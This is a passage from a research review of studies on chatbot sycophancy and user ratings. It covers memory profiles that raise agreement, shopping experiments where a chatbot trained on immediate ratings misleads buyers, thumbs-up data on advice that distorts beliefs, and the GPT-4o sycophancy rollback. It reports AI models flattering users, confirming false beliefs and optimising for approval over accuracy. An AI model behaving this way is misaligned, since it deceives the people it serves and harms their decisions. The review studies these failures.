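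Habituation explains the fading appeal of the warm versions better than the idea that users came to see the warmth as insincere. If they had, they would probably have begun to rate the warm versions as less helpful than the cold ones, and they never did. Neither experiment tested habituation more directly by giving people a few weeks' break, or a new chatbot with the same manner and a different name, to see whether the appeal returned.

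Kirk and colleagues did test memory. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbots with memory 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for the others. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. This lessens the concern that the three-week experiment, which lacked memory, missed the effect of users enjoying being remembered. However, memory can also change what a chatbot tells its users.

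### When the chatbot changes too

In both experiments, the researchers held the chatbot's style fixed to see how people changed. Outside the laboratory, the information a chatbot collects about its user can make it more agreeable.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 US students to spend two weeks using a chatbot for their everyday questions. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including schoolwork, cooking, health and money.

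The researchers then used these conversations to test five models. They took ten quarrels in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any of the students might have asked about them. Each model answered with no background information, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the human majority 81.5% of the time.

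| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

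Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in under a third of cases without a memory profile and in roughly three-quarters with one. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for some of the increase. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Three of the models also became more sycophantic when given long conversations that had nothing to do with the student.

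The experiment compared the chatbot's answers with and without two weeks of accumulated context. It did not track how agreeable the chatbot became from day to day, although Penn State's press release, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, makes the change sound gradual. The students also didn't rate the advice on the quarrels, so the results don't show whether they would have liked it. The researchers had to build their own memory profiles, because companies do not give outsiders access to the memory systems in their products.

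A larger, newer test supports the finding on profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models invented users' messages designed to tempt the models into agreeing when they shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to the match between profile and user.

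The two teams disagree about irrelevant text. In the larger test, a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the user's message, so a real product may behave quite differently depending on where it puts the stored information. The problem extends to plain facts. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a stored memory hinting at a wrong answer cut the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2%.

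Approval is harder to forecast because users might get bored with a given amount of flattery while the chatbot supplies more and more of it, and the two changes could leave ratings flat. If the chatbot becomes too effusive, people might find it off-putting. The results from the three-week experiment suggest that they would mind much less if it only became quicker to take their side.

It also makes early experience a poor guide for users. Someone might test a new chatbot in the first week, find that it will disagree with them, and decide to trust it. But they tested it before it had any information about them. By the third month it may be agreeing with them far more often, and they would have no obvious reason to test it again.

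## What happens to ratings when errors come to light

In the multi-week experiments, researchers never told people whether their chatbot's advice had been good. When researchers tell people promptly and plainly that a chatbot misled them, ratings drop sharply. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), satisfaction fell by more than a point on a five-point scale within minutes. But people can see their work go badly and still rate the flattering chatbot that misled them as highly as a better one, because they don't connect the result with its advice.

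### Rating the same chatbot twice

The 200 participants, all in the United States, each went shopping once in an imaginary online store. They needed an item with a particular feature, such as a television that plays 3D films. The store offered three options but hid their features, so participants had to rely on its chatbot. The experiment had six steps:

1. Participants asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, and had a second chance to ask whatever they had skipped.
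2. They bought one of the options or left without buying.
3. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 (the immediate rating).
4. Buyers learned whether their item had the feature they needed. People who had bought nothing learned nothing new.
5. Everyone rated their satisfaction again (the hindsight rating).
6. Buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

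Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of a conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome. Both were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B model.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |
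| Utility of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last row shows an objective score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged below zero, so on average they would have done better by buying nothing.

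Before the outcome, the two chatbots had nearly equal ratings (d = 0.05). Afterwards the gap was 1.06 points (d = 0.79), about twice the effect of flattery on quality ratings in the live chats by Cheng and colleagues. Ratings of the misleading chatbot also varied much more in hindsight (standard deviation 1.55) than immediately (0.94). We'd expect this if people who happened to get a suitable item stayed satisfied while the others rated the chatbot one or two.

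In the earlier worked example, learning the truth hurt the chatbot that had wrongly agreed and helped the one that had disagreed. Here it hurt the worse chatbot, but the better one's average rating barely moved. The better chatbot had less to gain because its customers already believed it, and its 23% regret means it had disappointed some of them too.

### Why the first ratings could not tell the chatbots apart

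When participants gave their first rating, they knew only what the chatbot had told them about the products. One of the team's sample conversations, with a simulated customer, shows why that is a problem. Two televisions, at $1,807 and $1,475, could play 3D films. There was no information on whether a third, at $953, could. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three could, and the customer bought the cheapest. The other chatbot pointed out the missing information, and the customer bought the $1,475 set. Both customers thought they had found the cheapest suitable television, and the misled one seemed to have got the better deal.

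More ratings of the same kind would not have solved this. With 100 people per chatbot, the 0.05-point gap has a margin of error of about 0.28 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, a company would need more than 6,000 ratings of each chatbot to detect it reliably, and would then conclude that the misleading one was better.

Individual ratings were no more informative. Users' immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with the utility of their decisions when the chatbot was misleading (p = 0.47), but the two were correlated when it was more truthful (p = 0.0005). If Liang and colleagues included all 100 people in each group, the second correlation was about 0.34, so even with the more truthful chatbot, immediate ratings accounted for only about 12% of the variation in decision utility.

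The chatbot made over-optimistic claims about products, which is similar to flattery but not quite the same. It told customers what they hoped to hear about a television, without endorsing their opinions or praising them. Training on immediate ratings also hardly changed the model's score on a standard test of sycophancy, which measures how much its answers shift with the user's stated preferences (70.0%, compared with 68.5% before the training). Ratings might fall less when people find out that they were wrong in a quarrel than when they find out that a television lacks a feature, because their pride gives them a reason to resist the news.

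The experiment was artificial in other ways that could push the result in either direction. Nobody lost money, and a real buyer stuck with the wrong television might be angrier. But a real buyer might also discover the problem weeks later and blame the shop or the manufacturer. Participants were also told to take the outcome into account in their second rating, which draws attention to it in a way daily life often doesn't.

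### The same wrong advice, with and without the answers

Everyone who bought something from these chatbots learned the outcome, so the experiment can't show how ratings would have changed if they hadn't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied whether people learned the truth. Its chatbots argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, and took the participant's side in exactly half of the first four conversations. Although the study wasn't about flattery, this design separates the effect of being wrong from the effect of being agreeable.

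In one of their experiments, 203 students each answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was either always right or always wrong. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the chatbot argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of (95% on average). The table gives the share of students it talked out of that answer.

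| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the answers were far less likely to follow the chatbot that had been wrong. Students who didn't see the answers followed that chatbot at least as often as the accurate one (the 10-point difference could easily be chance), even after four conversations full of bad arguments.

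Ratings followed a similar pattern in two smaller experiments by the same team, with 123 and 128 students. When students were shown the answers, they rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. They also found the always-wrong chatbot less likeable. When students weren't shown the answers, the reliability ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. These students suspected that the always-wrong chatbot made more mistakes, but followed its advice anyway.

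No real product is wrong every time, and a chatbot that always agreed with these students would have been right in about half of the first four conversations, because the researchers had picked two questions that each student had got right and two that they had got wrong. The closest comparison is therefore the chatbot with a mixed record in the first of the smaller experiments. Even students who had seen it fail twice in four conversations rated its reliability 3.9, almost the same as the rating for the chatbot that made no errors. In a later experiment with paid adults and the newer GPT-5, participants rated the half-right chatbot as less reliable and followed it in 55% of final conversations, compared with 90% for the accurate one. A mixed record can therefore damage trust, but less consistently than constant failure does.

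Seeing the errors also didn't tell people why the chatbot had made them. Students who had watched it fail four times thought it was about as likely to be mistaken (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). They could see that it performed poorly but couldn't tell whether they should also doubt its honesty. A user who catches a flattering chatbot in an error may have the same trouble. If they decide that the chatbot just doesn't know much about televisions, they have no reason to distrust its opinion of their novel.

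Jones and colleagues also found that when a chatbot disagreed with someone, its odds of winning them over were about 2.5 times as high if it flattered them in its first message, after adjusting for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the difference.

### An early test with factual questions

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, ran one of the first experiments on flattery and trust and found that flattery reduced trust. The 100 participants, from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they gave their own answer and then a final one. Before the final answer, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to on the other two. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used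 a version instructed to agree with whatever they said.

Of the 50 people with the standard chatbot, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the flattering one. Participants also filled in an eight-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Trust rose among users of the standard chatbot and fell among users of the flattering one, though no item fell by more than a point on a five-point scale.

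Participants were not allowed to look anything up, but Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question, to find out whether people objected to the flattery itself or only to being wrong. Among users of the flattering chatbot, trust fell clearly in the half who learned the answers (p = 0.0016) but not in the half who didn't (p = 0.26). This fits the results from Jones and colleagues, but it is weak evidence of a real difference, because each half had only about 25 people and Carro doesn't report a direct comparison of the two falls.

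Carro concludes instead that people distrust flattery whether or not they can see that it misled them. The evidence is 16 people who used the flattering chatbot for all three questions and never learned the answers. Fifteen said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 of those 15 said this was because it agreed with them. Yet all 16 used it even on the two questions where they could have ignored it.

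By subtraction, 13 of the roughly 25 people who learned the answers also used the flattering chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of those who didn't. That difference is well within chance, so learning the truth had no clear effect on use. The way Carro measured use may partly explain this. The chatbot endorsed people's own first answers, so anyone who consulted it, ignored it and kept their original answer counted as having followed it. The 58% may therefore overstate how far people trusted it.

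Carro excluded 70 of the 170 participants, some because the chatbot meant to flatter them gave accurate answers instead. This could happen only in the flattery group, so the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable. Carro also describes the flattery as highly exaggerated. Sun and Wang found that agreement seems less authentic when it comes with compliments, so some of the distrust may have been a reaction to the tone.

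Most participants said they would keep using chatbots, and 38% of those who had used the flattering version said they would do so under different conditions, such as with the standard ChatGPT. They blamed the odd behaviour on the customised version or the prompt Carro had given them, not on chatbots in general. They were right in this case, but people who encounter flattery in an ordinary product could reason the same way and assume that a better prompt will fix it.

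Later experiments on matters without a checkable answer mostly found the opposite. In Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, flattery raised trust. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people preferred the flattering chatbots to the objective persona, though not to the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the exception, but some of its decisions did have a correct answer.

The later experiments may have differed from Carro's in their results for reasons other than whether participants could check the answers. Their flattery was also subtler, and the topics mattered more to participants. People asking for the month of Napoleon's death want a fact, so a chatbot that only repeats their guess is obviously useless to them. People describing a quarrel may want support as well.

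### Bad results that users blamed on themselves

If seeing the outcome were enough to put users off flattery, flattery should do badly in technical work, where a program either improves or doesn't. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two programs, one that predicted who earned a high income and another that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, with a more flattering chatbot for one and a less flattering chatbot for the other.

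Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received another model's list of the student's likely misconceptions. The more flattering one was also told to support the student's beliefs. The other was not, and it tended to correct the listed misconceptions. It probably corrected students more than an ordinary chatbot would, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm that flattery does in practice.

The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant as good as a program with all four errors fixed. Students averaged 49.3% with the less flattering chatbot and 4.8% with the more flattering one. Scores with the more flattering chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made their programs worse.

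Students asked each chatbot a similar number of questions based on a misconception, and relied on both about equally often. But when using the more flattering chatbot, they spent 47% of their working time acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed their own mistakes, compared with 3% for the other. Quizzes before and after each task showed that students' mistaken beliefs moved towards the truth with the less flattering chatbot but not with the more flattering one.

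Even so, the two chatbots received similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 12 of the 24 students said they noticed no difference, another five mentioned only things like formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described a difference related to flattery. Bo and colleagues had planned the sample to detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or larger, so they could easily have missed a preference as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found. But they would probably have detected a collapse like the one in the shopping experiment.

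The students could display their program's scores, and they thought the program had improved less with the more flattering chatbot, but they didn't blame the chatbot. One student thought the result was poor because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because their questions hadn't been open-ended enough. A third admitted, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

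Candour could even make a user trust a chatbot less. One student was convinced that the income program wasn't overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere). The less flattering chatbot correctly explained that it was, but the student ignored the explanation and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for insisting on it. Nothing in the session had convinced the student that the chatbot was right, so its correct advice looked like an error.

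Knowing about flattery didn't help much either. Half the students told the interviewers about real chatbots that had changed their answers to agree with them, yet several of these students noticed nothing during the experiment. They had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and a difficult task distracted them. Longer use might have given them more chances to notice, but it would also have given them more results to explain away.

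### When an outcome counts against the chatbot

The four experiments differ in what people learned about the chatbot's advice.

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Whether the item had the feature they had asked about | Satisfaction with the misleading chatbot fell by 1.09 points out of 5 |
| Jones and colleagues | The correct answer to the question they had just discussed | Reliability was 1.6 points out of 7 lower for the always-wrong chatbot than for the always-right one |
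| Carro | For half the participants, the correct answer to each question | Trust in the flattering chatbot clearly fell only in that half |
| Bo and colleagues | How well their program was performing | No detectable difference in helpfulness or reliability |

In the first three cases, the outcome could directly contradict something the chatbot had said, such as that the television could play 3D films. The programming students got numerical feedback just as fast, but a low score didn't contradict any particular statement. It could have come from bad advice, an error they hadn't found yet or their own clumsy code. They also didn't know the maximum score, and the researchers had deliberately not told them which of several scores to improve.

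So people seem to correct their ratings when the outcome is clear, comes promptly and bears on a specific claim the chatbot made. Jones and colleagues randomly varied whether people saw the answers, so we can be fairly confident that a clear outcome matters. The evidence that it must bear on a specific claim is weaker, because it comes from a comparison between very different experiments and from what a few students said in interviews. No one varied the delay, and in all four experiments people learned the outcome within minutes. We can reasonably suppose that the effect weakens when the news comes months later and the user barely remembers what the chatbot said, but the experiments didn't test this.

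These conditions apply to some kinds of flattery more than others. If a chatbot agrees with a false statement of fact, the truth contradicts it directly. Praise is harder to refute, because a user whose business plan the chatbot called "brilliant" can blame investors if they turn it down. Validation, such as "You did what's right for you," often makes no claim that later events could contradict.

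Predictions, by contrast, can be checked. If a chatbot says that a friend will have forgotten a missed invitation by the weekend, the user can find out then whether it was right. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a chatbot on personal matters could ask for such predictions and record them. A few correct ones wouldn't prove that its moral judgement was sound, but repeated errors in the user's favour would be a good reason to stop relying on it.

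### After trust has fallen

None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, so they don't show how long the damage lasts. Research on other kinds of AI error suggests that the damage can outlast the error. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confident wrong answers lowered people's trust in a system during later interactions. When the system was unreliable on only one type of question, people lost trust in it mainly for that type. Similarly, a user who stops trusting a chatbot's advice about televisions might still trust its advice about their marriage.

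Trust also depends on who reveals the error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested this with a social chatbot called Drew, which told participants something false. They then learned the truth from Drew itself, from a web page or from an expert chatbot. All three corrections changed participants' beliefs equally well. But Drew kept its credibility only when it corrected itself, because participants took this as a sign of honesty and attributed the error to incomplete information. Even then, some trusted it slightly less than before.

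This could make it too easy for a flattering chatbot to win back lost trust. A chatbot that gives in to users will usually admit a mistake as soon as they complain, and they may take the admission for honesty when it is only more agreement. None of these experiments tested that. An apology after a complaint may impress people less than an unprompted correction.

We also don't know whether disappointed users would leave. Buyers in the shopping experiment could return a television but couldn't choose another chatbot, and Carro's participants could stop using theirs but had no replacement. Researchers could find out by inviting the same shoppers back a month later to buy something new and letting them pick either chatbot. If most of the people who had returned a television picked the chatbot that misled them, the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 would have reflected temporary annoyance rather than a lasting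 loss of trust.

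## What thumbs data and product use show

Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude give more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could mislead them. They give far fewer when they have acted on Claude's advice and regret it, but still give more than average when they have come to believe something false and acted on it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports these results, which are the closest field evidence on what happens to ratings after bad advice. (Sharma also led the 2023 study of which answers human raters prefer.) Claude's users brought their own problems, and some later told it how things had turned out, whereas people in the experiments worked on tasks set by researchers and learned about errors within minutes.

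### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot can lead someone astray. It can distort their beliefs about the world, their judgements about what is right or important, or their actions, so that they act against their own values.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives the example of a user going through a rough patch with their partner. If Claude agrees without question that the partner is manipulative, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, it may displace values they really hold. If it drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, they may have done something they would not have done on their own.

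Researchers can't usually tell from a conversation what someone's values are or what they did next. The team therefore mainly measured the potential for distortion, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

Only the distortion of beliefs comes close to sycophancy. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely by making things up. For value judgements, the grading instructions excluded cases where Claude endorsed a judgement the user had already made, unless Claude itself went on to condemn other people. For actions, the typical case was a user who asked Claude what to say and got a complete script, which need not involve flattery. The ratings therefore show how people react to several kinds of bad influence,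 including flattery.

### How the team classified rated conversations

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and processed them in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
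2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest for each kind of distortion.
3. If a grade was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.
4. The researchers calculated the share of thumbs that pointed up in each group and compared it with the share across all rated conversations.

A person checked the grades by rating 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for related conditions such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same grade as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%, though the latter is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Haiku also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

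The team tested the third step much less thoroughly. They adjusted the instructions until the model's output matched their own judgement on a handful of examples.

| What could be distorted | Thumbs-up rate when there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
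| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users probably gave the high ratings in the middle column largely because they got what they asked for. They typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", received a definite answer and rarely objected. They might have given a thumbs-up for the reassurance, or just for the convenience of a ready-to-send message.

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a difference in topics doesn't seem to explain the ratings. Topic could easily have mattered, because conversations about relationships are much more likely to distort someone's judgement than conversations about software, where users may give a thumbs-down when a program fails to run.

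### What changed when people acted

The users who expressed regret had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Afterwards they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their ratings resemble the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where satisfaction fell once customers learned that the chatbot had misled them.

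The people with false beliefs had often suffered too. Some had ended relationships, lost money or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed, and some thanked it for showing them the truth. Bad consequences lower ratings only if the user traces them to a mistake.

This kind of unrecognised error was also more common. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the team found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Both figures are probably too low, since many people never return to a conversation to say what they did.

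The contrast between the two groups comes partly from how they were defined. Opus used regret as one sign of a distorted action, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Similarly, enthusiastic agreement helped identify people who had adopted false beliefs. So the results show that ratings follow what users think of the outcome, but not how often bad advice leads to regret.

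How often people return to report bad advice matters a lot to a company. Suppose 1,000 people act on bad advice and later regret it, but only 50 return to the conversation and say so. If 30% of those 50 and 90% of the other 950 give a thumbs-up, the overall rate is 87%, and the company would see hardly any sign that the advice had gone wrong for all 1,000.

The evidence on value judgements is inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues write that they found no case where Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgement, either in the December sample or in the thumbs data they looked through while developing the automated check. Yet they chart and discuss a rating for such cases in the thumbs data. The check may have flagged some when it ran on the full sample, but the team had no confirmed example to judge them against. The result for regretted actions is more reliable.

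Even that result may depend on few cases. At the December rate, 500,000 conversations would contain about 90 regretted or otherwise distorted actions. The true number could be higher, because people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out.

### Who clicks, and what they are comparing

Most users never explain why they click a thumb, and differences in who clicks can look like differences in satisfaction. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's coding help and 70% are satisfied with its personal advice. With coding, satisfied users rate 2% of conversations and dissatisfied users rate 4%. The thumbs-up rate is then

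(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.04) ≈ 54%.

If people who are pleased with personal advice feel more grateful and also rate 4% of conversations, the thumbs-up rate for advice is 70%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from how often people click a rating.

Those habits can change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become riskier, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users have fewer to report. Personal conversations would then make up more of the feedback even if they had not changed.

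The team also analyzed each conversation separately. If a user sent a disastrous message on Monday, then complained in a new conversation on Friday or stopped using Claude, that later reaction would not have affected the results. A thumbs rating on a whole conversation also doesn't show whether the user gave it before or after regretting the message.

Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more candid answer. Finding out would take an experiment like those by Cheng and colleagues. As a partial substitute, the team tested one of Anthropic's preference models on invented conversations and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged answers with potential for distortion.

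### How good ratings led to a bad release

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows the risk of trusting thumbs data over other evidence. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal (a score used in training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

A model in training receives several such signals, and developers decide how much weight each one gets. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a moderate change could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads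 by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points.

If the main signal has only 60% of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and small user trial looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the checks a new version had to pass tested for it.

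The company chose to rely on the favourable ratings rather than a few testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had probably noticed something that ordinary users could easily miss, because they spent a lot of time with each new version and could compare its manner with that of earlier ones. Users in the trial mostly wanted answers to their questions.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides complimenting users, the withdrawn version had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

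OpenAI published no thumbs-up rates or usage figures from before and after the release, so it isn't clear that users liked the flattery at first and then turned against it. Most users may have kept liking the update while a minority objected strongly, which an average rating would hide. People in a small trial also see only their own conversations, but once everyone has an update, they can compare answers and find that it flatters all of them.

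The reversal came within a long weekend, too soon for many people to learn how a chatbot's advice about their marriage or career had turned out. The objections more likely came from people who recognised the flattery itself, much as trust fell at the most flattering levels in Yu and Rau's experiment. OpenAI promised in its first statement to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice that disappoints people months later, but that is a different problem from the one that came to light in those few days.

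### Attachment to GPT-4o

Less than four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most people. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Many users protested, organising under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% said that people depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote, apparently believing that no other model could take over the character.

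On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the protest hashtag from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the final removal and then declined gradually. About 40% of the posts with interpretable text gave a reason for keeping the model. Wu used another model, GPT-4o mini, to sort these reasons, with up to two per post.

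| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social values | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history | 11.4% |

At least some people approved of an agreeable chatbot for months, and strongly enough to campaign for it. This is better evidence of commitment than participants saying at the end of a paid experiment that they would use a chatbot again. It also suggests that people who are strongly attached to a chatbot may be slow to correct their opinion of it, because someone who thinks of it as a friend may forgive its bad advice as they would a friend's.

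But grief over losing a chatbot doesn't show that people still enjoyed talking to it as much as before. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became sadder about parting from warm chatbots even as they found them less engaging. Wu's largest category also combines trust with emotional support and relationships, so it doesn't separate people who thought GPT-4o was competent or honest from those who simply missed it.

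### Why the protest is a poor test of flattery

GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides how readily it agreed with people. Some users found it less creative or less reliable. One Reddit user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had valued GPT-4o's criticism of their fiction, and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers reactions in Japanese and English, includes complaints about faulty reasoning as well as expressions of grief.

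Many users also called the newer models cold. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, concludes that the difference was not in empathy. People can be sure they have lost something without being able to identify it, so their descriptions are weak evidence that they missed being flattered.

The way OpenAI removed the model also angered users. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%). Some of these users might have objected just as strongly to losing a blunt chatbot without warning.

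The protesters were not typical users either. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and those Wu studied came from 6,270, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. People who were relieved to see GPT-4o go had little reason to post under a hashtag for keeping it. The version the protesters wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, though it may still have been quite flattering. One Reddit user remembered the April version as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's account.

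When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This doesn't show that the other 99.9% had tired of flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so if the percentage refers to all users, most of them may not have had the option. Subscribers had to select it instead of the default, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had picked.

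OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a "Friendly" style and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Some people may have left GPT-4o because they could now get much of what they liked about it from the newer models. GPT-4o's small share of use therefore doesn't show whether people's taste for flattery faded or lasted.

### Users who notice flattery and stay

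Reddit discussions show more clearly what people do once they think a chatbot is flattering them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana analysed discussions among 54,014 people on a large ChatGPT forum. Some recognised flattery from the extravagant praise that opened every answer. Others noticed that the chatbot contradicted itself when they reworded a question. One user advised against asking whether bananas might be causing an allergic reaction, because ChatGPT would follow the hint and make the danger sound severe. The user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead, to get a more balanced answer.

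The researchers estimated that 9.46% of the discussions included negative feelings about flattery or related behaviour, and 9.96% included positive ones. About 1.4% included concerns about addiction, roughly the same share included accounts of lost trust, and 0.26% included worries that praise gave people an inflated view of themselves.

These percentages are rough. The researchers found the discussions with 73 search terms, some as broad as "conversation" and "political", and used word lists to count themes and feelings. This method could count a user who wrote "I love how honest Claude is by comparison" as positive about flattery. The figures show that both reactions were common on the forum, but they can't establish which was more common, even there.

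Some of the people who valued flattery knew they were being flattered, so pointing it out would not change their minds. They included people who were isolated, had low self-esteem or were recovering from trauma. One user who worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. Another, defending a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce although it never challenged her, said that was probably what she needed.

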